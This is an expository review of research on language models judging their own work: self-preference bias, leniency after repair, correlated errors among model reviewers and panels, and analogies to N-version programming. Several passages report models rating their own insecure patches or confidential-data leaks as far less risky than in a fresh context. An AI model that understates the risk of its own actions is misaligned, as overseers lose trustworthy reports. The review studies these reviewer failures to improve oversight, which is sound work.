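Khullar and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several Claude models. They compared the ratings models gave in a fresh context, in answer to a follow-up question about work from their previous turn, and in the same reply as the work itself.

The most informative results come from code, because tests supply the ground truth. The models wrote patches for real software problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, then rated the correctness of each patch from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated passing patches from failing ones using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with a tie counting as half. A value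 of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn arrangement and 0.89 in the same turn. Its chance of ranking a failing patch above a passing one therefore rose from about 1% in a fresh context to 8% and 11% in the other two.

GPT-5's AUROC fell because its ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. An equal rise would have left the AUROC unchanged. Suppose two passing patches are rated 7 and 9, and two failing patches are rated 3 and 6. Both passing patches rank above both failing ones, so the AUROC is 1, and adding a point to every rating keeps it at 1. But if only the failing patches gain two points, the 6 becomes an 8 and passes the 7. One of the four pairs is then in the wrong order, and the AUROC drops to 0.75. A developer could offset an equal rise by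 requiring a higher score for approval, but that would not restore the separation lost when failing patches gain more than passing ones.

The bias also affected decisions. In one test, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as their own work. The patch had been written under the influence of a planted comment. In another test, a model with access to email in a simulated office could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of such a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Shifts in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

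In the coding tasks, the bias was strongest on-policy, when models rated patches they had just written. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even if the conversation presented the patches as its own. The follow-up question alone is therefore unlikely to explain the higher ratings, since it would have raised the ratings of other models' patches too. This also means that off-policy tests, which use a fixed set of examples from elsewhere, can miss the bias. A developer could test a reviewer on other models' patches, find that it works however the conversation is arranged, and then use it to review its own patches, where it is less reliable.

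Since only the conversation changed, this is an effect of authorship. For code, though, placing a patch in the model's turn usually didn't produce the effect unless the model had actually written the patch. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognize their own answers in some way, but the experiments don't show how.

This leniency can appear even when a model did not choose the action it is rating. Ratings shifted on 200 computer-use scenarios that were prepared in advance and included phishing emails and fake technical support. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* similarly reports that models forced to click a phishing link rated the click as 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

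Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating risky code, and found no consistent effect on the bias. Their tasks were short and simple, so the size of the bias in an agent's long working session is unknown. The models they tested are also at least a generation old.

### Telling a model that it is the author

Khullar and colleagues also showed models an insecure patch in a fresh context and told them that it was their own, told them that another model had written it, or said nothing about who wrote it. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale, far less than they shifted when its own patch was placed in an assistant turn.

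Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to contradict this in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. To rule out any influence of writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 prewritten sentences. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities. For each judge, the researchers paired one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had rated about equally without a label. They then presented each selection once as "your own selection" and once as the work of "another language model". Ratings averaged 0.43 points higher under the "your own" label, and all ten judges gave higher average ratings under that label. The selection's true source had no measurable effect.

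The two results are closer than they look, because a shift of 0.43 is about 7% of the range of a scale from 1 to 7, and half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, rated from 1 to 10, the label raised the overall rating by only 0.2 points and slightly lowered the feasibility rating. Khullar and colleagues would probably have counted an effect that small as negligible. Labels may also matter more for stories, where a judge has little other evidence, than for a patch with a visible security hole.

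### Leniency after a repair

A reviewer may also become more lenient because of what it has just done. Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, had three open models check mathematical solutions that people had verified as correct, so every error the models reported was a false alarm. In some trials, the same model had already audited a different solution and responded to a request to repair it earlier in the conversation. This reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of similar length, for every combination of the three models and five wordings of the request.

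The solutions came from a benchmark rather than from the model, so this does not test authorship. For two of the three models, most of the earlier audits had also found nothing to repair. The leniency was not clearly harmful either. With the main wording, false alarms fell by 2.8, 3.5 and 6.5 points in the three models compared with no earlier exchange, while detection of real errors fell by only 0.3, 1.6 and 1.2 points. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that the models became more reluctant to report errors, with no clear change in their ability to tell good solutions from bad ones. By contrast, GPT-5 did become worse at telling good patches from bad ones when rating its own.

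The reluctance helped because these models already flagged too many problems. A hand check of 50 false alarms from one of them found that 82% were simply wrong. The same shift could do more harm in a reviewer that already overlooks many errors. Other models may also shift in the opposite direction. The exchange significantly increased false alarms in one of two models that the researchers had excluded because instructions to be strict or lenient barely affected them.

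### Why a model might favor its own answers

The first studies of self-preference compared different texts. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported that models judging news summaries could recognize their own and tended to favor them. The better a model was at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it favored them, which suggested that recognition might cause the preference.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a simpler cause based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a model. If a model gives each word of a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity is 4, and a text it predicts with certainty has a perplexity of 1. A model's own answers usually have low perplexity for that model, because it builds them from words it considers likely. Judges gave disproportionately high ratings to text with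 low perplexity, whether or not they had written it. On this account, a model favors its own answers because they are predictable to it, and it doesn't need to recognize them as its own. The bias would then be inherited rather than caused by authorship, since the same weights determine what the model writes and which texts have low perplexity for it.

Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that self-preference grows when a model repeatedly refines its own answer. Familiarity could also explain this, because each revision may bring the text closer to what the model favors, even if the answer is no better.

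Chae and colleagues count their experiment as evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each model's selections followed a characteristic pattern, so a simple classifier could identify, about half the time, which of the ten models had made a selection. Yet when the selections had no labels, the judges showed essentially no self-preference after adjustments for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge. This result excludes two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. But the experiment may not be a fair test of the perplexity explanation. If models favor their own wording, the preference should disappear here, because all the selections consisted of the same prewritten sentences.

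### When the model's own answer really is better

A strong model should often prefer its own answers to a weak model's, so how often it does so is poor evidence of bias. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) separated justified from unjustified preference by using mathematical, factual and programming questions with known answers. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. More accurate models preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of about 0.8 on each kind of question.

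Most of this preference was justified. On the mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct about 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose it 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model's answer was rarely the wrong one. Suppose a model's answer is right in 95 of 100 such cases, and the model chooses its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 96% of its 99 choices in its own favor are correct, but it has missed four of its five errors. The 86% figure matters more for self-audit, whose purpose is to find errors.

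Even this measure can't establish a preference for the model's own work. A question that a model answers wrongly is usually one it finds difficult or misunderstands, so it may be unable to recognize a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing comparison. Whenever a judge had given a worse answer than a competitor, they replaced it with another model's worse answer to the same question and had the judge choose again:

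Excess self-preference = P(judge picks its own worse answer) − P(judge picks another model's worse answer)

They applied this to reproductions of four earlier studies, covering 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies would have reported. In 44% of the experiments, the judge showed no bias or favored the other model's worse answer over its own.

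The remaining excess was not the same for all models. On a set of everyday requests and questions, the Qwen2.5 models gave these results:

| Weights in the model | Probability of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | +4.9 points |
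| 14 billion | 24.9% | +9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | +11.9 points |

The smallest model picked its own worse answer half the time, but it picked other models' worse answers just as often, so it was probably guessing. The largest model made fewer mistakes, but about half of them were in excess of the number it would have made with another model's answer in place of its own. Its answers may have deserved some of that extra preference, because the replacement answer only had to be worse than the competitor's, not equally bad, and a large model's losing answers are probably better than most. These requests also had no single correct answer, so other models decided which answer was worse.

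The finding by Roytburg and colleagues means that most of the failures had little to do with who wrote the answer. This is not very reassuring for someone who relies on self-review, because the judge still chose the wrong answer.

This may also explain why researchers disagree about whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence of a benefit when they compared the judge's own answers with other models' equally wrong ones. Reasoning may help a judge recognize wrong answers in general without making it more impartial about its own.

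### Measuring preference without a right answer

Most questions people ask a model have no single correct answer, so researchers need another way to judge an answer's quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own answer with the score from independent judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead tested judges only on answers of similar quality. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and treated two answers as equally good if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale.

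Each of the 20 models then chose twice between its own answer and an equally good one, with the order reversed the second time. Yang and colleagues counted how often it chose its own answer both times, and subtracted a baseline, which was how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answers 74% of the time, 31 points above its baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19% of the time, 23 points below its baseline of 42%. Eight models favored their own answers, nine were biased against them, and three showed no clear bias.

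Some of these biases may not be real. The two scoring models typically disagreed about the same answer by 0.38 points, more than the difference allowed within an "equal" pair. If Claude's answers were slightly worse than their scores suggested, what looks like modesty would be accurate judgment. The subtraction corrects for judges that change their choice when the order of the answers changes, but not for their other preferences, so a judge that favors long answers and also writes them would seem to favor itself. Four of the 20 models did no better than chance even when one answer was clearly better, so their results mean little.

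Model judges can still favor their own answers when given specific grading criteria. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether answers met a list of yes-or-no requirements. They divided each judge's rate of wrongly crediting its own answers by its rate for other models' answers, so a ratio above 1 means favoritism. The ratio was 1.54 for GPT-5 and 0.71 for Llama Maverick. For Claude Sonnet it was 0.93, which is not clearly different from 1.

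Newer models also favor their own answers to medical questions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from practicing US doctors. Each model then ranked each question's eight answers without being told which model had written each one. The researchers compared the rank a model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by an average of 1.22 places.

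GPT-5.6 Sol showed the largest difference. The published results imply that it ranked its own answers about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them about 4.7. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers only 0.97 places higher than the other judges did, but they already put its answers in about second place, which left little room for a larger difference. The smaller of two Qwen models showed the least bias, at 0.32 places, and its answers were the weakest. Counting only how often a judge put itself first would have made the Qwen model look unbiased and Claude Opus 5 look extremely biased.

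The choice of measure can reverse the result. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competing answers. Both could happen if it scored all answers strictly.

Revealing which model wrote each answer made little difference. On the 200 questions where Ansari and colleagues tried this, the bias fell from 1.24 places to 1.15. This result is better explained by familiar style or shared standards than by a preference for the judge's own name, although a model may not always know which name is its own. Judges also favored answers from their own developer's models, but those answers included the judge's own.

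Ansari and colleagues measured how much a judge disagreed with the other judges, not how accurate it was. If GPT-5.6 Sol uses unusual criteria for a good medical answer, both when writing and when judging, it will rank its own answers higher than the other judges do, and that ranking could be correct. The researchers have asked doctors to review the answers, but that review is unfinished.

A model reviewing its own work may seem to favor its answer only because that is the answer it was shown. *Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (2026) reports a test on 254 mathematics problems that the small model Qwen3-8B had solved correctly and another model, Ministral-8B, had got wrong. When Qwen3-8B reviewed its own answers, it kept 253 of them. When it reviewed Ministral-8B's wrong answers to the same problems, it gave the right answer to only 157, and on most of the rest it kept Ministral-8B's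 answer. If Qwen3-8B were strongly attached to its own conclusions, it would have returned to them even when shown a different answer. It seems instead to have been drawn toward whichever answer it was shown.

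## Is a fresh session or a different model an independent reviewer?

A user who wants a more independent review can start a new session, choose another model from the same family, switch to a different developer's model, or ask several models at once. A new session hides who wrote the work. In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, that was enough for GPT-5 to separate its good patches from its bad ones almost perfectly. But a new session leaves inherited bias in place, and switching to another model helps with that bias only if the new model makes different mistakes.

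### The same model in a new session

In *Cross-Context Review*, an experiment from March 2026, Song Tae-Eun used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, with five planted errors in each piece. For example, one function that counted working days included Saturdays, and one script credited OpenAI with a protocol that Anthropic had created. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

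| Review | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original instructions | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | The whole conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | The whole conversation and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

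The F1 score combines the two columns before it, so a reviewer can't score high by flagging everything or almost nothing. The second review in the same session was the only one that the fresh session clearly beat. The fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than a single self-review, but that difference could easily be chance, and the self-review found slightly more of the planted errors.

The first version of Song's paper reported a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song later discovered that 92% of the findings recorded for one self-review run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so they may not have been the model's unedited output. The corrected version excludes that run, and most of the advantage disappears.

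Even the remaining result does not isolate the session's effect. The model reviewed the Korean work in Korean in the original session but in English in the fresh ones. It could also see the first review when it wrote the second, so it may have left out errors already reported in the first.

The fresh session missed about 73% of the planted errors, including 60% of those Song classed as critical. A program matched the findings to the errors, and it may have been too strict. Inherited bias probably doesn't explain most of the misses, because Claude had also produced the planted errors and presumably knew enough to recognize them. A model may find it harder to spot mistakes it made unknowingly.

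Song also used fresh sessions to review the paper itself. One found 15 errors in the draft, and a later one found 10 more, all in the references, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. The first published version still cited Tsui's paper for two figures that do not appear in it. Song corrected this after checking every citation against its source.

### A different model

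In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, school mathematics and science questions. They calculated how much more accurate a model's answers would become if it kept trying until a reviewer accepted one. The gain was smallest when a model reviewed itself, larger when the reviewer was another model from the same family, and largest when it was from a different family. Stronger models were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers and those of models in the same family.

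Factors other than independence may explain part of this pattern. When a strong model reviews answers from other families, those answers often come from weaker models and contain more errors to remove. Some models had also already checked their work. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A further review adds less if the model that wrote the answer has already corrected the errors it can detect.

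They also measured how similar two models' solutions were in wording and content. Reviewers accepted wrong answers more often when their solutions were more similar to the author's, even when the two models came from different families. This supports choosing a reviewer that solves problems differently, though similar pairs may also be pairs of strong models, whose wrong answers are more convincing.

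In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues looked for shared mistakes in the answers of over 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that use multiple-choice questions. On Helm, where each question had three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

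Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But those tempting options can't explain why some pairs of models agreed more than others. On Helm, when both models were wrong, two from the same company agreed only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, but two that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On HuggingFace, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared architecture added 7.6, and the same increase in accuracy added 5.

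More accurate models may therefore be less independent of each other. Mislabeled questions could produce some of this effect, since two accurate models would both give the right answer and the leaderboard would count both answers as errors.

Models sold under different companies' names aren't necessarily different models. When Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

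These shared errors distort reviews. Kim and colleagues graded models using one model's answers as the answer key. This method overrated models that were less accurate than that one, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the key was wrong.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the raw rate of agreement is a poor measure of similarity. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a measure called CAPA that corrects for this. It uses the probabilities each model gives to all the options, which contain more information than the chosen answer alone.

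To find the observed agreement on a question, they multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add up the products. This is the chance that the models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its probabilities. They average it over all the questions and compare it with the agreement expected from two unrelated models that are equally accurate:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

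Suppose each question has four options and two models each give the right one an average probability of 0.8. Unrelated models would agree on the right answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. They would agree on a wrong one with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.013, so the expected agreement is about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated ones would.

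Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others to 8,707 questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjustment for each model's accuracy.

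The adjustment relied on multiple-choice accuracy, but the judges had graded written answers. If models that resembled the judge also wrote more accurate answers than their multiple-choice results suggested, they deserved some of the extra credit that looked like favoritism. Still, the result suggests that barring a model from judging itself doesn't remove the favoritism if a similar model does the judging. Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

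### Why a different family may not help much

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared error, using 15 open models from five families and five sets of claims. For this comparison, they trained probes instead of asking the models for answers. Probes are simple classifiers that use a model's internal numbers to predict whether a claim is true. Mass-mean probes compare the numbers for a claim with the average numbers for true and false claims, and logistic probes fit a standard statistical classifier to the same numbers.

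With mass-mean probes, the error correlation ρ was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same, at 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With logistic probes, that share was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%).

This follows from the shared-error formula, in which one term is the product of the two error rates and doesn't depend on correlation. If each judge accepted 20% of false claims, a drop in ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 would lower shared error only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Using a slightly less accurate reviewer can cancel that reduction. Two families in this study had only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. The following breakdown of shared error excludes them.

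| Probe | Pairing | Overlap expected by chance | Extra overlap from correlation | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Mass-mean | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Shared error varied far more between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%, so testing a particular pair is more useful than looking at which companies made them. These figures come from short claims that the models processed without reasoning first. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model reviews another's work.

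### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring shared error normally requires knowing the correct answers, which a user seldom does. Gorbett and colleagues therefore developed a test that uses pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If a judge accepts both, a user can tell that it has made a mistake without knowing which claim is true.

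In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction exposes the shared error. In the other 4, both reject the true claim, so their answers are consistent and look like correct ones. The rate of shared error is 10%, but a user without an answer key can establish only that it is at least 6%. Gorbett and colleagues call this lower limit the consistency floor.

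In the experiments with the models' own yes-or-no answers, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset, after an adjustment for the models' tendency to say yes. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the test could show only 2% to 11% to be false.

The test is least useful for models that rarely contradict themselves. The lower bound it gives on their errors can be close to zero even if they share many errors, just as the blood-cell technicians' counts were consistent despite a common bias.

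### Panels of models

If each member of a panel is right more often than wrong and the members err independently, a majority vote becomes more reliable as the panel grows. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli tested this with nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the majority label as correct.

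Kohli used a formula from survey statistics to estimate how many independent votes a panel of *k* judges with average error correlation ρ is worth:

Effective votes = *k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

With nine judges and ρ at 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the result above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as its best member (71.8%). On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Using judges from different families did not make their errors independent. The three pairs with the most correlated errors each combined judges from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the judges reasoned before answering, their errors became more correlated, and the nine judges were equivalent to only 1.94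 independent votes.

The models' unanimous answers were also less reliable than those of independent judges would be. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Some of those answers may have been defensible, because people disagree on many items in the dataset. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes. By the same formula, ten people's labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes. This comparison favors people, because their majority defined the correct answer.

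A panel can still be better than self-review. *Nine Judges* compares the panel with its best member, whereas *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares a panel with the model that wrote the answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote several answers to each problem, and either it or a panel of other companies' models chose between them. The panel did better on all seven benchmarks. In another test, a panel of three open models beat a majority vote among one model's repeated answers on four benchmarks, by 1.4 to 16.7 points.

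### Eight models as peer reviewers

The most realistic test of a panel comes from academic peer review. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Wei and colleagues (2026) had up to eight models review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi. The human reviews, later discussions and decisions came from conference records.

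Individually, the models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But eight models together predicted human scores only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers would. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Even combined, the eight reviews didn't mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers raised.

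These figures measure agreement with people, who can also be wrong. Human reviewers often notice different things, so a second group would also miss some of the weaknesses the first group raised. The main count of omissions also gives the models no credit for real problems that only they noticed.

Reading each other's reviews did not correct the models' shared errors. Their scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

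The models' reviews also affected the final decision. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that nine models acted as adjudicators and recommended whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read reviews by models, but on only 5.8% when they read the human reviews. Some of this difference is expected because the conference based its decisions on those same human reviews.

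A panel can also have a bias that a majority vote does not remove. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel of models decided whether reviews had detected errors planted in scientific papers. To check the panel, one of the researchers redid its 132 decisions for one paper and agreed with 127. In all five disagreements, the panel had credited a review with a detection that the researcher rejected. This is only weak evidence of a lenient bias, because all five would fall on the same side about 6% of the time even if disagreements were equally likely in either direction.

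### Independently written programs

Engineers encountered the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and the system uses the result that most of the programs produce. The system's reliability depends on whether the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could not discuss the project with each other, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases and compared the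 results with those of another program they had tested extensively.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. Most were more reliable than their programmers had estimated. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

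About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. In one shared fault, students checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson used students from two universities, but all of the common faults they had identified by then involved programs from both.

Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the critics had misrepresented their work. They had concluded only that engineers should not calculate reliability as if the versions failed independently, not that extra versions were useless.

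Their data show that a second program was very useful. The published counts imply that an average program failed on about 700 of the million tests, while two programs picked at random both failed on about 13. A second program would therefore have exposed about 98% of the first one's failures. That may still not be safe enough for an aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability such systems need.

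Language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with N-version programming again.

### Shared difficulty

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had given a mathematical explanation for such shared failures in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and the hard ones cause trouble for everyone. Let θ be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on a given input. Two programs picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this is

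P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which two programs would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written in complete isolation fail together more often than that. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard and 10% of programs fail on each of them, while no program fails on the rest. An average program then fails on one input in 1,000. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would both fail on one input in a million, but here they both fail on one in 10,000.

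The experiment fits this explanation. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when Knight and Leveson asked them which parts of the task had been hardest.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, the two programs can fail together less often than independent programs would. For language models, this would favor a reviewer that is strong where the model that wrote the work is weak, whoever developed it.

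Researchers disagree about whether shared difficulty also explains the correlations between language models. In *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, Zinner (2026) analyzed models' answers to 27,842 questions. Before adjustment for difficulty, the typical pair had a CAPA of 0.498. After adjustment, the typical correlation between models' remaining errors was −0.018, practically zero. Which models tended to fail together also had almost nothing to do with who developed them.

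Kohli reached nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Kohli treated an item as hard if people disagreed about it, whereas Zinner estimated difficulty from the models' own mistakes. If all the models had learned the same misconception, the affected questions would look difficult under Zinner's method even if people found them easy. So Zinner's result doesn't rule out an inherited bias that all the models share.

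When two models make the same error, a user who relies on their agreement gets no warning, whatever the cause. If the question is hard for everyone, the user needs a more capable reviewer, but a person or a tool might easily catch a misconception that only the models share.

### A better reviewer or a more independent one

A reviewer whose errors are correlated with the author's can still be worth using if it is accurate enough. Suppose the author accepts 20% of false claims and the reviewer accepts 10%. At the average correlation that Kohli measured, the reviewer misses about a third of the author's errors. A completely independent reviewer could accept 33% of all false claims, more than three times the correlated reviewer's rate, and do just as well.

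Gorbett and colleagues found direct evidence for choosing a reviewer for its accuracy. They trained a detector to find shared errors among claims that two models' probes had both accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82, and did just as well with data from only one of the models. Their more accurate logistic probes outperformed the detector, reaching 0.90 on the same claims, even though they had been trained only to tell true claims from false ones.

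King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, report that AI peer reviews were better than reviews by well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Editors and authors had judged those human reviews unusually good. This is compatible with the results of Wei and colleagues, since one model's review can be better than one person's even if seven more models add little to it.

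Kohli could identify the most accurate judge only because the items had known answers. The most accurate judge also differed between two datasets with the same kind of task. It was Qwen3-32B on one and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the other.

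## Where do shared blind spots come from?

An author model and a reviewer model can learn the same error from human writing during pretraining, from post-training that rewards the same kinds of answers, or from text that another model wrote. Correlations between models' errors can't show which of these is the cause. To find out, researchers have to change one stage of training, keep the others the same, and see whether the bias changes.

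### Biases learned in pretraining

If most human writing on a subject repeats a mistake, a model that predicts that writing well will tend to repeat it too. Developers train their models on many of the same websites and books, so the models can learn many of the same mistakes.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models get their cognitive biases from pretraining or from later training. They trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two collections of sample instructions and answers, Tulu-2 and Flan. OLMo's developers had originally used Tulu-2, and T5's had used Flan. They repeated each combination of model and collection three times to allow for randomness in training.

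They then measured 32 biases by asking each question in a neutral version and in a version with something irrelevant added. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked how much to allocate, but in the second version they first asked whether the amount should exceed 74%. If the biases came from the sample answers, the models trained on Flan should have had similar biases, whichever pretrained model they came from.

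The models resembled others built on the same pretrained model. Itzhak and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the members of a group are more like each other than like outsiders. The score was 0.104 when they grouped models by pretrained model, 0.028 when they grouped them by sample answers, and 0.014 when they grouped them at random. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained.

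This is causal evidence, because the researchers chose which model received which training. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a good deal. OLMo and T5 also differ in design and size, so the experiment can't show that the pretraining text was responsible. Later training also mattered. In a test of whether prior beliefs affect judgments of valid arguments, both pretrained models scored close to zero, but after their original post-training, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. When the researchers swapped the sample answers, most OLMo models stayed negative and most T5 models stayed positive. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining leaves a hidden tendency, which later training brings out.

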